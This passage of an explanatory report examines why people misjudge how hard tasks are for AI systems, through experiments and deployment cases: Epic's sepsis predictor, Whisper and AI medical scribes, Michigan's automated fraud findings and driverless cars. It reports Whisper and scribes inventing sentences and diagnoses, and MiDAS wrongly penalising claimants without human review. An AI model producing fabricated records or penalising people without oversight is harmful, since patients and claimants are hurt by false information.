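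These groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier round with 309 people also found less overuse under the black-box description, but no increase in the number who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had not realised which set was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second round. The result is encouraging for anyone introducing a system, because a plainer description takes no extra effort, but the experiment needs repeating with more people.

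The final experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that people have approved, so it typically fails by giving good advice on a different question. When asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might compare brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

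Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers and two useless ones from a chatbot called Dewey. Half saw useless answers that were more reasonable, and half saw stranger ones. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had used Dewey. The stranger mistakes put people off even though most of Dewey's answers are useful. An organisation that starts checking everything after one ridiculous error may also be inferring that the system is often wrong. Such an error shows that the system fails in ways a person would not, but it is weak evidence of how often it fails.

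In a 2024 experiment summarised in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants saw how an agent did on one task and predicted how it would do on another. Their predictions were good when the agent was a person and poor when it was a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

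ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. A current model would probably get nearly all of these school questions right, so projection would do little harm on them. The experiments are still useful evidence about people, who made confident predictions even though they couldn't tell from a question's difficulty where that model would fail.

### Errors that should have put people off

If people project human difficulty onto machines, they should stop using a system sooner when it fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

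Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with a fork. Each group saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. A higher bid showed more willingness to rely on the tool.

| Hypothesis | Result |
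|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Supported: average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard tasks | Not supported: 23 cents after easy-task errors, 25 cents after hard-task errors |
| The extra effect of easy-task errors grows when there are several errors | Not supported |
| Three easy-task errors reduce use at least as much as five hard-task errors, within a margin of 5 cents | Supported |
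| One easy-task error reduces use at least as much as three hard-task errors, within the same margin | Not supported |

The one favourable result for easy-task errors is weak evidence, because the 5-cent margin was larger than the entire 2- or 3-cent effect of seeing two more errors. The hypothesis could have passed the test even if the difficulty of the failed tasks made no difference.

Anthis and colleagues did find a sign of projection in a questionnaire. People who saw errors on easy tasks became less positive about how useful AI would be to them than people who saw errors on hard tasks. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors if the errors had been on easy tasks. The researchers had not predicted this second result, so it is more a hypothesis for another study to test than a finding.

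One explanation is that the pattern was easy to learn. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, and every error fell at one end of the range, so they could work out where the tool failed and bid accordingly. The pattern would be harder to learn in most workplaces, where errors are scattered among thousands of outputs. Another explanation is that participants' expectations changed, but too little to affect a bid of about 25 cents. Dewey's errors did change behaviour, but they varied in how strange they were, not in how hard the question was. The experiments give stronger evidence that projection explains what people expect from AI than that it explains how much they use it.

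### Overestimating the time saved

People can also judge a machine's ability correctly and still be wrong about what they will gain from it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task on average. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot made people about ten seconds slower.

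The same team's *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports similar results from 1,237 participants, who predicted their unaided times accurately but underestimated their times with AI by about 58 seconds. The chatbot saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no clear difference on the easier ones. The two papers share a team and a type of task, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

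Both papers measure how much benefit people expected from the machine, not how hard they thought the task was for it. Using a chatbot to add 27 and 56 can take longer than doing the sum by hand, even when its answer is correct, because the user has to type the question and read the reply. The smaller study excluded wrong and careless answers before comparing times. The chatbot took under three seconds to respond, so a faster one would hardly help. When people predicted the benefit, they overlooked their own work in using the chatbot. Someone estimating how long a human check takes could make the same mistake by counting the seconds it takes to approve an output but not the minutes it takes to open the original document and compare the two.

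Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In the larger project, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the simple tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. They were also more likely to think AI was faster. Professionals can make the same mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time.

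Qi and Wang themselves contribute a mathematical model of the effects such beliefs can have. In the model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI system. If the worker overrates the system, they put in too little effort, and over some range a more capable system can lower total output. This result depends on the model's assumptions rather than on experiments. But it points to a risk for human checks, since a reviewer who thinks the system rarely fails has a reason to look less closely.

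### Other reasons a task looks easy

Skilled people often cannot say how they do their work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), gave the example that almost no one can explain how they recognise a face. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found that expert surgeons who described an operation from memory left out more than half of what structured interviews revealed. A manager who asks an expert what a job involves may therefore get a short list and conclude that the job is simple.

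Hidden steps caused the most trouble when programmers wrote every rule by hand. A system that learns from examples can reproduce steps that nobody described, if the examples include the cases where those steps matter. For instance, a claims assessor may phone an employer when a payslip looks odd, but the stored file might contain only the payslip and the final decision. A system trained on those files could not learn about the call.

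Watching someone do a task well also makes it look easier. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, showed people videos of skills such as dart throwing and the moonwalk. Those who watched a video 20 times were more confident that they could perform the skill than those who watched once, but they performed no better. Viewers saw what the performer did without learning how it felt to do it. The experiments tested people's confidence in their own abilities, so they apply to machines only by analogy. A manager watching an experienced clerk sort letters sees the letters go into the right trays but doesn't see the clerk's hesitation over the ambiguous ones.

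People also overrate their understanding of how things work. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to write a full explanation. The effect was much weaker for procedures, such as how to cook a dish. Many jobs are procedures, which limits how far the finding applies to work. It may apply better to the machine, because a manager who feels they understand how a scanner or a language model works could be as mistaken as the participants were about zips. Asking the manager to write down, step by step, what the system does with an unusual input is a simple way to find out.

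People misjudge difficulty when they assume that a working demonstration means most of the work is done. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, building on an earlier criticism by the linguist and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had repeatedly treated an early success as the first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

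Dreyfus was writing about general intelligence, which is much harder to achieve than competence at a bounded task. The fallacy still applies to bounded tasks on a smaller scale, because the easy cases come first. A demonstration is usually short and uses clean, typical inputs that the presenter chose. Even if the presenter picks ten cases at random, a system that is wrong 5% of the time will get them all right about 60% of the time. Dreyfus drew on historical cases rather than experiments, so his evidence shows that people make this mistake but not how often.

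### Moravec's paradox

The best-known claim about which tasks are hard for machines is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. The popular version is that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

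Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Over a billion years, evolution gave the brain elaborate machinery for seeing and moving, which people use without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it and it feels hard. On this view, the effort a person feels reflects how recently their ancestors acquired the skill, and is a poor measure of how much computation the task requires.

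In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a fair sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are the ones on which people and machines differ. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both, so no one writes papers about it. Predicting hit songs or stock prices is hard for both, so most serious researchers leave it alone.

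Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Difficulty for people then correctly predicts difficulty for machines in 800 cases. But someone who hears only about the other 200 will think that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in small, closed worlds with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. Open-ended reasoning requires common sense, which the paradox counts as hard for machines. Computer vision was also once a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning (training large neural networks) suddenly improved object recognition, and people stopped using vision as an example.

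The objection is a convincing argument against treating the paradox as a law, but it does not show that difficulty for people is a good guide to the tasks an organisation is likely to consider. A hospital has no need to buy AI to measure the brightness of an image, and it will not find a system that reliably predicts the stock market. Its shortlist, like the researchers' reading list, therefore leaves out many tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. Human difficulty could be a poor guide to the tasks on the shortlist even if it is a good guide to tasks in general.

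### Easy questions that current models still get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also tested consistency. They had written the questions in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question four times. A model passed a group only if all 16 answers were correct. The same five models passed 86% of the groups on average. The weakest of the 18 models got 69% of single answers right but passed only 19% of the groups.

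Scores inevitably fall when one mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure. If a model made errors independently on 3% of tries, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got wrong on only some tries. Asking a question again can expose only the errors that vary between tries.

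Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Giving models more time to reason helped greatly on symbolic tasks but very little on visual ones. With more time, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 98% of the mathematical and rule-following groups, up from 55%, but only 70% of the visual groups, up from 67%. A pharmacy that trusted such a model to count tablets in a photograph because it was very good at mathematics would be wrongly assuming that the two skills go together in a machine as they do in a person.

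The people in the study also made mistakes. Four people tried each original question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Individuals were right 91% of the time on the questions that were kept. The best models scored higher on a single try, though on a set that also included the variants. A person checking a machine's answers can therefore be wrong even on questions that are easy for people.

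The exam's results also fit Moravec's paradox, but they can't be extended to tasks in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models got it wrong. This is Narayanan's point about selection, since the comparison left out every question that all the models on the panel got right. Across the exam's 19 types of question, the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 (where −1 would be a perfect reversal and 0 no relationship). People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Models did especially badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

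The paradox holds only as a weaker claim, that success at a task people find hard does not guarantee success at one they find easy. The exam supports this directly, because selection cannot create an error that the models do not make. The weaker claim is enough for deciding on a human check, because an impressive result on one task is no substitute for counting errors on another, whether or not machines generally find easy things hard.

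### Whether people usually expect too much

The mechanisms above mostly make people underestimate how hard a task is for a machine, but people have also overestimated it. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected too little of ChatGPT on the hardest questions. Moravec thought it might be impossible to give a computer the perception of a one-year-old, but machines now routinely recognise objects in photographs. In 2026, AI helped to produce computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Kelly and colleagues mention both results when they introduce an exam on which the best models sometimes count mugs incorrectly.

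Anyone who judged by human difficulty would have expected those results to be among the last a machine achieved. They may have come early because, as Narayanan argues, AI improves fastest where it can get quick and accurate feedback on its attempts, as in chess, and slowly where it cannot, as with legal arguments. Formal proofs provide such feedback because a computer can check every step. Asking how clear the feedback is also helps with narrow systems, since a task with clear feedback is easier both to train a system on and to audit. But clear feedback does not determine the error rate, because a system can still meet inputs unlike those in its training.

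People probably underestimate difficulty less often than we remember. Journalists and researchers write about a hospital that abandons an expensive system, but rarely about a program that sorts the post correctly for ten years. Narayanan notes that programmers solve thousands of easy tasks without any fuss. A list of famous disappointments therefore cannot show that most predictions were too optimistic. Showing that would require predictions recorded in advance, for tasks chosen without regard to how they turned out. The mathematics experiment comes close. Its average prediction was almost exactly right, because people were too confident on easy questions and not confident enough on hard ones, and these errors balanced out. However, it covered only one model and one school subject.

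Even if people overestimated the difficulty of tasks as often as they underestimated it, the tasks they chose to automate would turn out harder than expected more often than easier. Suppose a company considers 100 tasks that are easy for a machine and 100 that are hard, and misjudges 20 of each. It automates the 100 tasks that look easy, 20 of which are hard. It also rejects 20 easy tasks, but it never builds those systems, so the only mistakes it discovers are the tasks that were harder than it thought. Someone asked to judge a system that an organisation has already chosen should therefore expect the task to be harder than the organisation thought.

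## Tasks whose difficulty showed only in use

Predicting sepsis, writing up medical conversations, detecting benefit fraud and driving a car are bounded tasks that people did every day before anyone automated them. All four looked manageable, and organisations learned how hard they were to automate only after deploying systems. The trouble came partly from the tasks and partly from how organisations built, bought or managed the systems.

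### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Early detection seems well suited to software, which can check the pulse, temperature and blood results already in a patient's hospital records every few minutes. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

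Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The AUC measures how well a system ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. For example, if two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 1, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis who set off false alarms, at every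 possible alarm threshold.

The AUC alone does not show how many alerts will be right, because that also depends on the base rate and the threshold. With alerts set at a score of 6, the Epic model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of its alerts were right. Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information, because the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

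In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the gap between the two AUCs on how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built this way learns to predict that a clinician will recognise sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

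In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the model's performance depended on clinicians. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied when they stopped counting the model's predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
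| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. They had already done the hard part of the job, which was to suspect sepsis when there was little evidence. Their orders went into the records, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. An alert that comes after the antibiotics may be correct, but it is too late to help.

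Early prediction is also difficult in itself. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only predictions made before those orders. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the model both had less information early in a stay and relied on clinicians' suspicions. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, using different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. The two Michigan studies did not measure outcomes, so they can show that the model wasted attention but not whether it affected deaths.

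Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version there. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, about twice the old version's share. The new version performed nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

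False alarms remain the main problem. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

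There is only weak evidence that better prediction saves lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports 17% and 18.7% fewer deaths in studies of two other sepsis systems. Neither study assigned patients at random. One compared patients whose care teams responded quickly to alerts with patients whose teams did not. Quick responses may be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway.

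### Writing down what patients say

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, seemed to transcribe recordings very well, and it was more accurate than its competitors in OpenAI's tests. But a medical secretary transcribing a recording also recognizes when nobody is speaking and types nothing, which Whisper did not always do.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper sometimes filled pauses with invented sentences, called hallucinations. They used 13,140 short clips from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because the invented text tended to change between runs, they ran every clip through Whisper twice in spring 2023, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed from each other and were longer than what the person had said.

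They confirmed inventions in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method would miss any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times. About 38% of the invented passages were potentially harmful. In one clip, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Other passages contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or thanked the audience for watching. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), and more common in speech with longer pauses.

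Five other companies' systems invented nothing on the same 187 clips, which shows that a machine could transcribe them without making anything up. Koenecke and colleagues had picked these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems may invent text on other clips. By December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text on only 12 of the 187.

Silence remains a weakness of the underlying model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced this rate from 87% to 27% on a different set of clips by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). These rates apply to recordings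 without speech, so they are weak evidence of how often the transcription of a normal consultation goes wrong.

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical note. Drafting a note is harder than transcription. *For the record*, a 2026 review, points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to the words, while a note requires judging what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out. Doctors used to make these judgements as they typed, so the judgement involved was easy to overlook.

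At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the doctors' ratings of 356 drafts. The doctors judged that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misused something a person had actually said. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers rating notes of their own consultations, so they may have been unusually forgiving, and they could not notice that a draft had left out a detail if they had forgotten it themselves.

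Error rates for AI scribes can look very different depending on what researchers count. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained invented information. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one.

Before doctors had to find the errors themselves, Ontario's own evaluators noticed inaccuracies in the notes from most of the 20 AI scribes that the province went on to approve. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose the suppliers. In tests using two conversations, 12 of the 20 approved products recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine made up information.

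The minister responsible replied that doctors make the final prescribing decisions (CP24, 2026). However, the province did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note, a step the auditor recommended adding. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers choose carefully and people review the notes.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where an AI scribe cut the time spent on records by about 30% per visit and let doctors look at their patients instead of a keyboard. The scribe also turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults, but worse for children. No one has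 counted how many patients these errors have harmed. As of 2026, AI scribes are useful for drafting, but the evidence does not support filing their notes unread.

### Matching records to find benefit fraud

People who claim unemployment benefits in Michigan report any wages they earn, and employers report what they paid. Comparing the two seems to need only subtraction. In 2013 the state introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), hoping to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). Bridge Michigan (2021) reported that the system's designers meant to save money partly by removing human review.

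In December 2025, Northern Express described the case of Martin, a claimant whose part-time job paid every two weeks. The state asked for weekly earnings, so Martin divided each payment in half. The employer reported what Martin had actually earned each week, and the figures didn't match. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud, and no person reviewed the finding. It took Martin a year and a half to overturn the finding, and he learned the details of the accusation only near the end.

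A caseworker could have cleared this up with a telephone call. Fraud means misleading the agency on purpose, and comparing records can show only that two numbers differ. When people handled the cases, they could ask why the numbers differed. Once the agency automated the decisions, it treated a mismatch as fraud and imposed a penalty, and claimants had to prove that the computer was wrong.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. After a member of Congress, Sander Levin, asked for an inquiry, the state reviewed 22,427 of them. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. That is the error rate among the reviewed fraud accusations, not among all the claims MiDAS handled.

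The 93% also excludes cases that people had worked on. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) separately reviewed about 28,000 other cases that the computer had identified but that had "some level of staff involvement". Even a lower error rate in those cases would not show exactly how many errors the staff had prevented, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Some of the errors came from a fault in how MiDAS imported data, not from the difficulty of judging fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press showed the fault, which often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. More than nine in ten findings were wrong, so an agency that had compared a few dozen with the original files would probably have noticed.

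MiDAS accused about 40,000 people in total. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Claimants also waited nearly nine years for a $20 million legal settlement, according to the University of Michigan's explainer. These sums don't fully measure the harm to people who lost their income while the state pursued them for money they didn't owe.

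Michigan kept MiDAS but left fraud findings to trained staff. This prevented automatic accusations but created delays when claims surged during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's summary of a state audit covering January 2020 to December 2022, staff closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals, but about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open at the end of that period. The agency had made no payments on nearly 80% of those. Meanwhile, the Detroit Free Press reported, the agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims. Returning the decision to people therefore did not make fraud easy to detect. Computers can compare wage records quickly, but in 2026 a mismatch is still only a reason to ask the claimant about it.

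### Driving

Most adults can learn to drive, and experienced drivers do it while thinking about something else. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as robotaxis the following year.

Progress was slower than Brin predicted. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, but announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel only in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023). It then grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Verge Today (2026) put its fleet at about 3,000 vehicles in ten cities. Brin's prediction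 was three years too early for some Phoenix residents, and off by much more for people in places that still have no service.

Drivers have to interpret unusual scenes, such as when they guess whether a pedestrian is about to step out or what a police officer's wave means. This work is easy to overlook in ordinary driving. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but a person who had seen her fall would have known not to move the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

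Companies also found that they still needed people to help the cars remotely. When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, such as a road that may be closed, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path, while the car keeps driving itself. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. This kind of help depends on the car requesting it, and in the San Francisco crash the car began to pull over by itself.

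Waymo's cars now have a much better safety record than human drivers. By the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about three, compared with an expected 58 or so).

These are the company's own figures, and they depend on its estimate of how often people crash on similar roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. To make the comparison fair, it counted only crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have reported them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reaches the same conclusion as Waymo. Accidents still happen,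 and federal investigators are examining one in which a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car had braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

### Why the difficulty stayed hidden

Early optimism arose partly because people judged a machine's task by how hard it is for humans. Testing failed to correct that optimism partly because the most important failures were rare. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once in 4.7 million miles, so even a perfect record over Waymo's first million miles would have shown almost nothing about such crashes. The usual measure of transcription accuracy, the word error rate, counts wrong words regardless of their meaning, so an invented sentence in one clip out of 70 barely changes it. Koenecke and colleagues add that a reader can guess that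 "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but has no way to tell that a fluent invented sentence is false.

Systems also lacked information that people had picked up without much thought. A nurse, for example, can see that a patient looks worse than the blood results suggest. Supplying the missing information sometimes helps. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that received video as well as sound in simulated medication histories, and found errors in only 2% of 2,160 items. But the scribe still recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "no known allergies".

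Developers often trained or judged a system on something easier to measure than what they wanted. Epic's first model used billing codes and clinicians' actions in place of the onset of sepsis, and Michigan used mismatched wages in place of dishonesty. Improving the substitute may not remove the problem. Epic trained its second model on a standard clinical definition, Sepsis-3. However, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before patients met that definition. A model that predicted the definition perfectly could therefore still alert staff after a good doctor would have started treatment.

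Finally, tests differed from real use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of Epic's first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Kamran and colleagues showed that much of this range can come from the choice of which predictions to count, even within one hospital. Results also vary between hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases with the second version, and another needed 37. Copying another hospital's threshold could therefore produce far too many alerts or far too few. A trial on the hospital's own patients would reveal this problem before anyone relied on the system.

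### Hard tasks and bad systems

A system may fail because the task is hard or because the system is bad. One way to tell is to check whether another system does better with similar information. Whisper's invented sentences were mostly a fault in Whisper, since five other systems transcribed the same clips without inventing any, and an update to Whisper removed most of them. Writing a good medical note seems to be hard for all current products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six in 2025, and none was consistently free of errors. Ontario's purchasing process failed when it approved products whose errors its evaluators had already seen.

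Epic's second sepsis model did better than the first in the same hospitals, so part of the original failure came from how Epic had built the model and from hospitals using it without local tuning. But many false alarms remain, and the comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders had poor early results, which suggests that predicting sepsis before doctors suspect it is also hard.

MiDAS is the clearest case of a system that was badly built and managed. Judging whether someone meant to deceive is difficult, but a faulty data import is an ordinary software defect, and officials chose to issue penalties without looking at the evidence. Driving was harder to automate than promoters of self-driving cars expected, since several well-funded companies needed more than a decade and some gave up. Management mattered there too, as Cruise lost much of regulators' trust by not initially giving them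 a full account of how its car had dragged the woman.

What an organisation should do about errors depends on whether the system is bad or the task is hard. If the system is bad, repairing or replacing it usually works better than paying someone to correct it indefinitely. A caseworker checking MiDAS's accusations would have had to reject 14 for each one they upheld, while repairing the data import would have prevented some of the false accusations. If the task is hard for every available system, changing supplier won't help much, and the organisation has to check outputs or give the system an easier version of the task. Waymo made its task easier by starting in one sunny, well-mapped area and adding cities gradually.

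## Measuring how often the system is wrong

To find out how often a system errs, an organisation can compare a random sample of its real outputs with the truth. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define an error, and decide how serious each kind is.
2. Choose the standard of truth, meaning the evidence that settles whether an output was right.
3. Draw a random sample of outputs from the place where people use the system.
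4. Have experts judge the sampled cases without seeing the system's answers.
5. Report the results, with their uncertainty, for each important subgroup as well as overall.
6. Repeat the measurement after any change to the system or its setting.

### What counts as an error

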